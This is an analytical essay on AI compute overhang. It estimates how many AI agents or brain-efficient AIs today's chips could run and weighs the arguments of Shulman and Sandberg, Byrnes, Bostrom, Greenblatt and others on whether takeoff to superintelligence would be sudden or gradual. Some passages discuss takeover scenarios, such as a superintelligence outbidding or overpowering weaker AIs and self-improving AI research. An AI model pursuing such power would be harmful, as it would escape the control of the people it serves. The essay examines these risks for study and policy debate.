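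Today's chips could support perhaps half of the 1.9 billion agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which one GB300, a Blackwell chip, ran 57.5 agents at once. Nvidia says the test used DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, running all 1.9 billion would take about 33 million GB300s, or roughly 80 million H100 equivalents, and the world has nearly 50 million. An H200 ran only 1.4 agents in the same test, so older chips would lower the number further. A Blackwell chip counts as only about 2.5 times an H200 when measured in H100 equivalents, so that unit is a poor guide to how many agents the world's chips can run.

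These counts measure hours or tokens, but effective AI labor also depends on the quality of the work. Suppose a model succeeds in half its attempts and a program can detect the failures, as with code that has to pass a test. Each finished task then takes two attempts on average, so the count falls by half. If people have to check every result, their time becomes the limit. For tasks the model never completes successfully, extra tokens add no labor.

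Current models fall short of employees on much ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November either, according to its *Our latest work*. A score of 65% doesn't make a model worth 65% of an employee, since a report with a serious mistake can be worth nothing until someone finds the mistake.

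### Long reasoning and teams of agents

Forecasts from before 2025 mostly assumed that a model would think in about as many words as a person does. Since then, developers have gotten better results by letting models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In the 2024 forecast that cash and Taylor discuss, Aschenbrenner equated a few hundred thousand tokens with a week of his own work. A year later, GPT-5 needed about that many for tasks that take a person an hour. Aschenbrenner assumed 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 an hour, so using GPT-5's actual consumption on the METR tasks would divide his count of workers by between 17 and 170.

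Chips also generate fewer tokens per second on long tasks, because a model refers back to everything it has read and written so far. In Epoch AI's calculation, the Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. An agent that reads files, runs programs and keeps notes on the results can easily reach 128,000 tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) says that such work now makes up most of the traffic when companies run models commercially.

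The drop is probably less than fortyfold for agents. Epoch AI treated every request as new, but an agent resends nearly the same text at each step, and the chips can store the results of processing it. Quilici and colleagues found that more than 95% of the input in their collection of agent sessions could be reused this way. Raw token counts therefore also exaggerate how much agents do. On OpenRouter, tokens used by agents grew 14-fold in about half a year while tokens used by people grew 2.8-fold, but 凤凰网 notes that nearly 70% of the tokens in an average agent request are stored text.

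Running agents in teams uses even more compute. If ten agents attempt the same task and the user keeps the best answer, it takes ten workers' compute to produce the output of one good worker. If they divide the task up, they also use tokens reading each other's work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for running agents, manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. In June 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. The median researcher is unlikely to have got 50 times as much done, so useful work per token has probably fallen, at least at OpenAI.

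Some of the extra tokens go to harder work. The share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. By May, about 81% of the individual users sampled in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* had given Codex a task that would take more than half an hour. Whether the number of AI workers rises or falls therefore depends on whether models become more token-efficient faster than users give them longer tasks. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* treats this as the main unknown in forecasts of AI's electricity use, and proposes tracking whether a human workday's worth of work takes more than the low tens of millions of tokens.

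Finnveden had predicted something like this. His figure of 23 million tokens per second works out to about 2,300 tokens per second for each of the roughly 10,000 people who Denain and colleagues estimate work at the leading AI labs. If each token were worth a second of a researcher's thought, AI would be doing thousands of times as much research as those people. It would have overtaken them much earlier, when a token was worth perhaps a two-thousandth of that. He concluded that AI would do a lot of mediocre or specialized work before any AI was broadly better than people. Much of the combined ability would come from models that think for a long time, split up problems, or produce many solutions and choose among them.

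On the METR tasks, GPT-5 used 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work, which fits this conclusion. But the argument assumes that quantity can make up for quality, and Finnveden acknowledged that it might not. In that case, people would keep doing most of the research until AI became good enough to do it, and AI would then overtake them by a wide margin. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* doubted that 100,000 copies of GPT-4 working together would be as smart as a GPT-7. The commenter expected groups of AIs to resemble human organizations, which get more done than one person but aren't much smarter. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. Today's agents support Finnveden's view much more for work that a program can check, such as code, than for work that depends on judgment.

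### What a brain-efficient algorithm would have to beat

A brain-efficient algorithm might not make AI labor cheaper on tasks that models can already do. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token. That is between 8 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s at human thinking speed, and between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at the token rates on the METR tasks. Reading the input adds to these numbers, but even if it raised them tenfold, most of the range would still be below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the central figure for the brain. OpenAI's hardware in 2025 could supply 7 million workers using GPT-5, but could run only about 100,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

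The number of workers could fall if companies replaced today's models with AIs that needed as much computation as a brain. At 40% utilization, the chips now operating could run about 16 million brain-equivalents if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 160 million if each needed 10¹⁴. By Li and Bye's figures, the same chips could supply tens or hundreds of millions of workers with the best current models. To justify the switch, the new AIs would have to be better at the work, and by definition they would be, since they could do what people do. They could take on jobs that current models fail at no matter how many tokens they use, and they might need much less checking.

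It would be harder for the new AIs to compete with today's models on price. Denain and colleagues calculate that GPT-5 could do a programming task for $1 to $10 when an engineer's time would cost $50 to $100. By caseymilkweed's estimate, an hour of such work takes half an hour on an H100, while a brain-equivalent at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would occupy at least one H100 for the full hour. Companies would have good reason to keep using ordinary models for routine work and save the new AIs for other work.

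The standard that a new algorithm would have to beat is also rising. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. An algorithm discovered in 2028 would have to compete with the models of 2028, and a capability that would have been a large jump over GPT-5 might be a small one by then. On the other hand, Li and Bye aren't sure that demand will keep up with the supply of agents. If it doesn't, many chips could be idle or doing work of little value when someone finds a better use for them.

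## Why might discovering a brain-efficient algorithm cause a sudden jump?

A brain-efficient algorithm could multiply AI labor suddenly because the chips to run it already exist. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) made a general argument from this idea, concluding that human-level AI would bring gradual change if it came early and sudden change if it came late.

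### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg began with a forecast that several AI researchers, including Moravec, had made in different forms. Sandberg gave the steps in *Why early singularities are softer*:

1. Processors as powerful as a human brain will be cheap by about 2040.
2. Within 30 years of that, cheap hardware will lead to human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AIs speed up the research that improves AI.
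4. An intelligence explosion will therefore happen by about 2070.

The version in the paper allows only two decades for the second step and expects human-level AI before 2060.

Sandberg found the hardware forecast plausible. He also thought an intelligence explosion was moderately plausible, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because humans didn't evolve to be good at AI research. Critics mostly dispute the step from cheap hardware to human-level AI, because people with a powerful computer still need to know what program to write.

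The evidence Shulman and Sandberg collected largely supported the critics. Better hardware had helped in chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software had often brought bigger gains. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, yet AI's intelligence had not increased nearly as much. Sandberg suspected the real bottleneck was inventing algorithms, because good ideas are rare and researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before planning the next. He thought 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

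Suppose first that hardware is holding AI back. Researchers would then reach human-level AI as soon as they could afford a large enough machine, so the first such AI would occupy something like the biggest supercomputer of its day. They would have little computing power left for more copies until hardware improved. Sandberg expected growth at the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, one copy would become 1,000 after 20 years. At the pace of AI chips since 2022, reaching 1,000 would take about six years.

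If software is what holds AI back, hardware would keep improving long after it was good enough, while researchers looked for the missing ideas. Once they found those ideas, they could immediately run many copies of the AI, or a smaller number of faster or larger ones. In *Why we need friendly AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom write that the AIs could soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

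The argument implies that the longer people expect the search for the right software to take, the more sudden they should expect the change to be. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a change that was both late and smooth.

For a brain-efficient algorithm, the world is in the software-limited case. Companies have already bought enough chips to run tens of millions of brain-equivalents at Carlsmith's central estimate, but nobody knows the algorithm. Today's language models look closer to the hardware-limited case, because labs train them on as many chips as they can get.

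The bottleneck that would make the discovery late could also limit what the copies achieved afterwards. If ten times as many researchers can't do ten years of work in one year, millions of AIs can't speed up AI research in proportion to their number. Faster AIs would shorten the thinking, but they would still have to wait for experiments. A late discovery could therefore cause a huge jump in the amount of AI labor but a much smaller one in the rate of AI progress. Work that is easy to divide among many workers would change first.

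### The size of the jump

The number of human-level AIs that the world's chips could run at human speed is

N = C × u ÷ (b × k).

C is the combined peak speed of the operating chips in FLOP/s, u is their utilization, and b is the number of FLOP/s a brain performs. The factor k is how many times more computation the algorithm needs than a brain does, so a brain-efficient algorithm has a k of 1. The formula covers only arithmetic, and N would be lower if each AI needed a large memory of its own.

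The chips now operating are together about as fast as 40 million H100s, so C is 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. With a utilization of 40% and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, N is 16 million divided by k. If the best human-level algorithm had a k of 1,000, these chips could run 16,000 AIs. If someone then found an algorithm with a k of 1, they could run 16 million.

Gradual progress could produce the same number in a few years. If k falls threefold each year while the stock of chips grows 3.3 times, the number of AIs grows 9.9 times a year, doubling about every three and a half months, and rises from 16,000 to 16 million in three years. The algorithm would then still need 37 times as much computation as a brain, and the larger stock of chips would have made up the difference.

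This table compares the two cases. The last column shows how many AIs the chips could run if someone found the brain-efficient algorithm that year.

| Years from now | Operating chips (H100e) | AIs if k is still 1,000 | AIs if k falls threefold a year | AIs once k is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16 million |
| 1 | 132 million | 53,000 | 158,000 | 53 million |
| 2 | 436 million | 174,000 | 1.6 million | 174 million |
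| 3 | 1.4 billion | 575,000 | 15.5 million | 575 million |

If k stays at 1,000 until the discovery, the discovery multiplies the number of AIs by 1,000 whenever it happens, but a later discovery adds more AIs at once. The first year of delay adds 37 million AIs to the jump, the second 121 million and the third about 400 million. If k falls before the discovery, the multiplier is smaller. After three years of steady improvement, it would be only 37.

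A delay adds less if chip production stops accelerating. If vendors kept selling chips at the rate projected for the end of 2026, the stock would nearly double in the first year and grow by a smaller percentage in each later year. The stock also seems unlikely to grow 3.3 times a year for long. In the gradual case, k takes 6.3 years to reach 1, and by then that growth rate would bring the stock to about 70 billion H100e, or roughly nine per person.

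How much the delay matters also depends on what we compare the new AIs with. The human workforce hardly grows, so each year of delay makes the jump larger relative to human labor. But ordinary language models run on the same chips, so the labor they supply should grow at least as fast as the chips do. Relative to that labor, the jump needn't grow with delay, and it would shrink if the models became more efficient.

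The brain estimate affects the size of the possible jump as well as the count. For a first human-level AI that needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, k would be 1,000 if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only 10 if the brain performs 10¹⁷. With the higher brain estimate, a brain-efficient algorithm would multiply the number of AIs only tenfold.

The formula also shows that the case for an early and gradual arrival depends on the algorithm's efficiency improving slowly afterwards. A developer with 1.7 million H100e, about what OpenAI had in December 2025, could run a single human-level AI at 40% utilization if k were 680,000. Shulman and Sandberg considered this situation gentle, since there would be no hardware for a second copy. Even all the chips now operating in the world could run only about 23 copies. But if k then fell to 1, those same chips could run 16 million.

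### Byrnes's route to a sudden takeoff

Byrnes also expects a sudden takeoff, but mainly because he thinks very little research separates a promising new kind of AI from superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that human brains have. He expects someone to discover it eventually, as part of a new paradigm with a very different learning algorithm.

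Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. A person can learn industrial design or how to pilot a new robot without anyone redesigning their brain first. Byrnes thinks the cortex does most of this learning. He describes it as 100 million repetitions of a similar unit, which together run a learning algorithm that nobody yet understands.

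Byrnes expects AI of this kind to need little hardware even for training. He guesses that it would take a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new AI would take about 2 × 10²². That is roughly as much as a brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s does in its first 20 years, which is 6 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s at peak speed could train the AI in a little over three weeks, and Byrnes expects training runs to last perhaps a couple of weeks.

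Byrnes then estimates how long it would take to get from the first clearly relevant system to superintelligence. By clearly relevant he means that the new AI does something impressive, such as useful research, and that many people come to see it as a path to human-level AI. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses that getting from one to the other would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps within a week. He contrasts this with AI 2027, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

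The low numbers follow from how Byrnes thinks each kind of AI learns. Language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so they become useful early, but he thinks it is unclear how to take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself from the start. Any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from doing useful intellectual work.

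Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. Developers of a brain-like AI could make it larger or faster, copy it, and combine what the copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in the 100,000 or so papers that neuroscientists have written about the details of the brain.

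Almost all the hard work would therefore happen while the new paradigm looked unimportant. Byrnes guesses the paradigm is 5 to 25 years away. He doubts its developers would release early versions, because they wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips and could better spend their time improving the algorithm. They could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would require a long lead and excellent secrecy, and would lengthen the takeoff by months at most.

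In this scenario, the world's stock of chips matters mostly after AI reaches superintelligence. Byrnes imagines a million very fast AIs, each as good at science as John von Neumann. If each needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to think at human speed, a million of them running ten times faster would need about 2.5 million H100e at 40% utilization, or about 6% of the chips now operating.

The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess that no experiment directly supports. A commenter on the essay argues that early versions of the new AI might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain and still be useful, which would make the change more gradual.

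Byrnes argues that companies could spend so much on AI without finding such a powerful algorithm because some hard problems have simple answers that take a long time to find. For example, researchers were confused for decades about causal inference, or how to work out what causes what, before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and not to find the new paradigm by themselves. Even if they did find it, he says, that wouldn't change his view of what happens afterwards.

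### Effort and difficulty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a formula for how quickly AI would improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into making the AI smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make it smarter. The formula has no agreed units, but it separates two reasons why a takeoff might be fast.

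*Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's guide for a reading group, summarizes Bostrom's argument. Bostrom expected the effort put into improving AI to rise once it reached human level, at first because it would attract money and attention. Effort would rise much faster after the "crossover", when the AI did most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, could be very low if researchers had everything ready except one last insight. A project could then grow by orders of magnitude by buying hardware. A brain-efficient algorithm discovered today would be such an insight, and it could be scaled up in this way.

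Byrnes uses the formula to explain how he differs from people who expect a fast takeoff from language models. They think AI is hard to improve and getting harder, but that effort will grow even faster as AIs join in. He thinks the difficulty will drop sharply when the paradigm changes, so takeoff will be fast even if effort doesn't increase.

As a rough calculation, if closing the gap to superintelligence takes 30 person-years, 15 researchers can do it in two years without help from AI. If it takes a million person-years, the roughly 10,000 people at the leading labs would need a century, while a million AI researchers could in principle do it in a year. On the language-model route, then, the speed of takeoff depends partly on how many AIs the world's chips can run. On Byrnes's route, a small team reaches superintelligence with hardly any chips, and the world's large stock of chips becomes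 useful afterwards.

Byrnes also gives self-improvement a smaller role than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky has long emphasized that AIs will be far better than people at AI research and will therefore improve themselves rapidly. Byrnes accepts that this could happen, but he thinks an AI that good at research would already be good at nearly everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the end of a takeoff that was already fast.

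Grace found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak. She argued that an overhang of cheap hardware can speed up progress only once, and that developers would probably have used it up before they reached human level. If more hardware can partly make up for worse software, a project with a nearly human-level AI has a strong reason to run it on as many chips as it can get. Byrnes gives a partial answer in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. People run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a startup or a university group might find the algorithm and try to reach human level with the chips it already had. It is hard to imagine a group with impressive results going without more chips for many years, but Byrnes's scenario requires two years at most.

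Grace also doubted that effort would grow as much as Bostrom expected. She imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spent 0.5% of their time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, which would barely speed up the next improvement. She also found that government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980 with surprisingly little effect on the measures of progress she checked. The search example is weaker now that researchers at OpenAI run teams of agents, but the renewable energy example still suggests that extra effort doesn't always bring faster progress. Neither example counts against Byrnes's scenario, because it doesn't require extra effort.

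### Would building AI sooner make takeoff gentler?

If a late discovery brings a more sudden change, building AI as soon as possible might seem safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). OpenAI describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that many people at the company thought it would be safest if AGI came soon and takeoff was slow. He expected an early AGI to make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", and thought coordination would also be easier. According to OpenAI, a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

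Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They think intelligence probably has threshold effects, so that steady progress can suddenly make a much bigger difference. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence took many generations but was still too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that took up much of the world's computing power might be just smart enough to invent better algorithms and chips. Soon afterwards there could be a thousand smarter AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. Yudkowsky and Soares see plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

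This objection points to the same gap as the example of the developer who can run only one AI with a k of 680,000. An early AI would have little spare hardware, but its algorithm would probably be very inefficient and could improve enormously. The chimpanzee comparison shows why an early start wouldn't guarantee a slow takeoff, though it doesn't show how quickly the algorithm would improve.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the hardware used to train an AI can run many copies of it as soon as training ends. For language models, this is a serious problem for Altman's argument. The cluster that trained Llama 3, for example, could run 1.2 million copies of it.

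The problem would be smaller for an AI that learned as efficiently as people do. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. If an AI went through 20 years of experience in two weeks, the hardware that trained it could then run about 520 copies at human speed, and any larger jump would require other chips.

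The last objection from *If Anyone Builds It* is that Altman set out to build much more computing hardware, when a company that wants a slow takeoff should avoid adding to the world's supply of chips if an overhang is dangerous. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety strategy* made the same criticism, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. This is a good reason to doubt that worry about an overhang guides OpenAI's decisions, but it doesn't show that the original argument was wrong, since that argument, if anything, implies that buying the chips was a mistake.

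In the discussion under the post, Byrnes used two thought experiments to show that getting AI sooner does not always mean a slower takeoff. If all the technical and economic progress of the next century happened tonight, AI would arrive much sooner and takeoff would last a day. If everyone on Earth instead hibernated for 20 years, AI would arrive much later but takeoff would be no faster. The effect depends on which ingredient comes sooner, so anyone relying on a chip shortage to keep takeoff slow should want algorithms to improve soon and more chips to arrive late.

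An engineer who works on AI chips defended the extra production, arguing that new chips don't create an overhang if developers use them immediately, because developers would see any dangers as their models grew. He added that AI chips suit the kind of network behind today's language models and might be unable to run a superintelligence with a very different design. Byrnes replied that a boom in specialized chips would still leave the world with more chips that could run a new algorithm. The engineer's first point is stronger if AI improves gradually, since the chips would run each new generation in turn. Using chips immediately would offer little protection against an algorithm that made them all far more productive at once.

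Byrnes's more basic reason for giving Altman's argument little weight is that he thinks the world already had more than enough chips when Altman made it. Epoch AI's sales data imply a stock of about 400,000 H100e in early 2023. At 40% utilization and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each AI, those chips could have run 1.6 million human-level AIs, and the chips now operating could run 160 million. Developers couldn't have kept the jump small by hurrying in 2023, because it would already have been enormous.

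This reply depends on Byrnes's low figure for the brain. If the brain's figure is instead 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chips of early 2023 could have run only 1,600 AIs, and today's could run 160,000. Another year of chip production would then make a big practical difference, because the number of AIs would still be rising toward the size of a large country's research workforce.

The best defense of building AI sooner comes from Hadshar and Lintz in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), although neither fully accepts it. They agree that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safest, but argue that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. As long as AI needs huge amounts of computing power, only a few companies can build it, and everyone knows which ones they are. Later, more companies could compete, and a new chip technology or a sudden rush of investment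 could add a lot of computing power at once.

They also argue that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because safety researchers can then study the powerful systems themselves, governments can respond to something that already exists, and people can get used to living with AI. Nobody has measured how much time hurrying would lose or gain, or how much more time during takeoff is worth, but commenters have offered guesses. One guessed that hurrying loses about six months now and gains three months later, which would make it worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months today. Another thought time during takeoff was worth ten times as much for safety research.

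History gives little support to the idea that waiting leads to a burst of progress. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for cases resembling a pause in AI, in which supporting technology built up and progress was rapid once the pause ended, and concluded that there were none. A comment under the post reports a possible exception between the world wars, when the total tonnage of the US Navy, and perhaps of the Italian navy, seems to follow this pattern, although the tonnage of the other great powers' navies doesn't. These cases are only a loose guide to AI, because companies would probably keep buying chips for existing models while researchers looked for a brain-efficient algorithm.

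The argument for building AI sooner is strongest when limited to the claim that, for any given stock of chips, takeoff is gentler if algorithms improve early and in many steps than if they improve late and all at once. In the table above, three years of steady progress reduce the remaining jump from 1,000-fold to 37-fold. By the same logic, slower growth in the number of chips would also make takeoff gentler. In 2010, Sandberg considered deliberately slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want to. He also suggested speeding up research on brain emulation, which he expected to depend more on hardware, though he warned that gaps in neuroscience could delay it and create the same overhang.

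Even this narrower argument assumes that AI companies can find the improvements by working faster on the systems they have. If Byrnes is right, they can't, because the important discovery belongs to a different paradigm that language models don't lead to. He also doubts that having weaker AIs first would make the world much safer. A superintelligence that appeared after five years of competent AIs could still outbid them for chips or overpower them.

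## Would such an algorithm arrive in one step or improve by degrees?

A brain-efficient algorithm would multiply AI labor suddenly only if the best algorithm just before it was much less efficient. A thousandfold efficiency gain spread over six years would make the number of AIs grow quickly, while the same gain within a week would make it jump.

Byrnes expects something close to the sudden version, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to improve smoothly into superintelligence. In the gradual scenarios that he associates with Paul Christiano, the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so everyone can see that something enormous is happening.

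### Would someone have found it already?

According to Byrnes, Christiano objects that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier. He lists a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The first three are weak examples, because no large industry was spending billions of dollars to find them. Chain reactions are a better example, because physicists couldn't have produced them before they understood the nucleus. Byrnes suggests that a similar gap in understanding could be holding back AI.

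The search for such an algorithm may also have barely started. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimates that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030. Until recently, few researchers could have afforded to test many algorithms at that scale. Even so, the commenter gives only about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if progress with language models stalls.

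Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote a reply to Byrnes that doesn't depend on whether the new paradigm exists. He argues that the paradigm's first versions would work poorly, and that developers would combine them with language models and need enormous computing power to get useful results. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train an AI that automates large parts of AI research.

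Labs have enough hardware to train a much less efficient version. If a brain-efficient AI took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, one that learned a thousand times less efficiently would take 3 × 10²⁶. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization could do that in about three months. Byrnes doubts that anyone would, because he thinks researchers would rather spend a few months making the algorithm faster than wait a year for one training run. His argument is convincing for a university group with a few GPUs, but less so for a company that already owns a huge cluster and sees a promising result.

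Greenblatt also thinks developers could make the change more gradual by training a brain-like AI to imitate people. Human brains don't learn from 10²⁶ FLOP worth of well-chosen text, but a modified brain algorithm might, and it would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability. Byrnes replies that imitation could interfere with learning. When Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. A language model in her place would learn to say what Bob said in the same situation. Byrnes expects that giving Alice this reflex would make her learn less. Greenblatt answers that language models do more than repeat, since training on miscellaneous computer code, for example, makes them better at many other tasks.

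In the same exchange, Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played fairly well but had little to do with what followed. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies a more gradual change than Byrnes expects. Language models would first automate a substantial part of human work, and a new paradigm would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing power.

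### What could hold it back?

Byrnes's main challenge to the gradualists is to name the bottleneck. Like Grace, Christiano would expect developers to use up the easy advantages, such as making an AI larger or faster, before it reaches human level. Byrnes agrees that any one easy advantage might get used up early, but he argues that something else must then be limiting progress. For takeoff to be slow, that bottleneck has to let the AI do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and Byrnes can't think of one that would.

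Greenblatt expects a long period in which the algorithm itself is inefficient. AIs would already be better than people at some tasks, but would need perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts. Closing that gap would take real research, and until then developers could also run short of chips. He thinks even a simple idea can take a long time to perfect. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, he says, but it took many years of work to develop.

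Another commenter imagines that the brain relies on about 20 separate innovations. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation probably helped when it appeared. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI that was extremely expensive to run or could do only unskilled work. A reply compares the researchers' task to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies its parts one at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

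Byrnes accepts that early versions would be worse, but he says nobody would notice them because they couldn't do anything that language models can't already do. This argument gets stronger as language models improve, since a new paradigm has to be better to impress anyone. But better language models also mean that more AI labor exists before the discovery, so an AI that merely passed them would change less than it would have in 2025. For a sudden takeoff, Byrnes therefore needs the new AI to go far past them almost at once.

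His analogy for that is AlphaZero's quick climb from skilled to far superhuman play. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, with less than a threefold increase in computation. But progress elsewhere in the human range was slower, and Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AIs that match top people at research, he expects each tenfold increase in computation to bring a smaller gain. At the rate he suggests, the same climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

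These factors would slow takeoff only if the first version already needed many chips. If it trained on ten H100s, as Byrnes expects, 300 times as many would be 3,000, which any big AI company has. If it needed a million H100s, 300 times as many would be 300 million, more than any company could get.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell considers a takeoff within days or hours possible but unlikely, partly because he thinks software soon catches up with hardware. Each new generation of video game hardware allowed new kinds of games, and programmers needed only a few years to learn what it could do. They reached the limits of the old Atari consoles long ago, and no engineer is likely to get a modern game engine running on one. Cannell thinks AI is similar. Evolution produced many designs over hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly converged on the same solutions, which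 researchers have since rediscovered. Any design that was suddenly orders of magnitude better would have to be very different from these and extremely hard to find. It would also have to run well on chips that engineers increasingly build for the current approach to AI.

Byrnes (2026) agrees with part of this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which favors the view that people working on a machine learning problem quickly approach the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, unless the paradigm changes. But if programmers quickly get the most out of a new console, researchers should do the same with a new paradigm. The video game example therefore supports a sharp change once a new paradigm exists. Byrnes and Cannell's real disagreement is over whether one remains to be found.

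Cannell adds that every year of smooth progress is further evidence against a sudden jump, but it counts mainly against people who thought a jump was likely that year. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new paradigm was 5 to 25 years away, so he also expected smooth progress in 2026.

### Chess programs on old computers

In chess, researchers can measure how much better old hardware would have performed with later software. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips made for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how strong a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have been on old machines by having it play thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself. He concluded that it would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Better software could therefore do the same job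 with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

Hippke repeated the estimate a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of how many positions Stockfish can examine per second on real old processors instead of general ratings of their speed. By the new estimate, which he considers closer to reality, Stockfish 8 would have needed a good home computer from 1997. The programs people actually had on their home computers reached that level around 2006.

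Chess therefore had an overhang of about ten years, and it disappeared without a jump in ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since 1951. Hippke's plot of yearly ratings shows one jump, in 2008, but he thinks it comes from the way one association compiled its list, since similar lists don't have it.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), also by Hippke, reports that the 2013 version of Stockfish needs 32 times as much computation to play as well as the 2021 version, so the program became about 1.5 times as efficient each year on average. Good desktop processors became eight times as fast over the same period. Hippke attributes 50% to 70% of the improvement in chess ratings to better software, though he tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less. The 32-fold gain probably includes a change of method, because a commenter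 recalls that Stockfish only began using a neural network to judge positions in version 12.

New software also depended partly on new hardware. When Stockfish 8 had half as much computation, its rating fell by 14 points at the highest speed that Hippke tested, but by 335 at the lowest. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to play equally well on a computer from the 1990s. Hippke warns that an advanced AI might need a type of hardware that isn't yet common. If so, the chips already in data centers would be of little use to it, and companies would have to build new ones before the number of AIs could jump.

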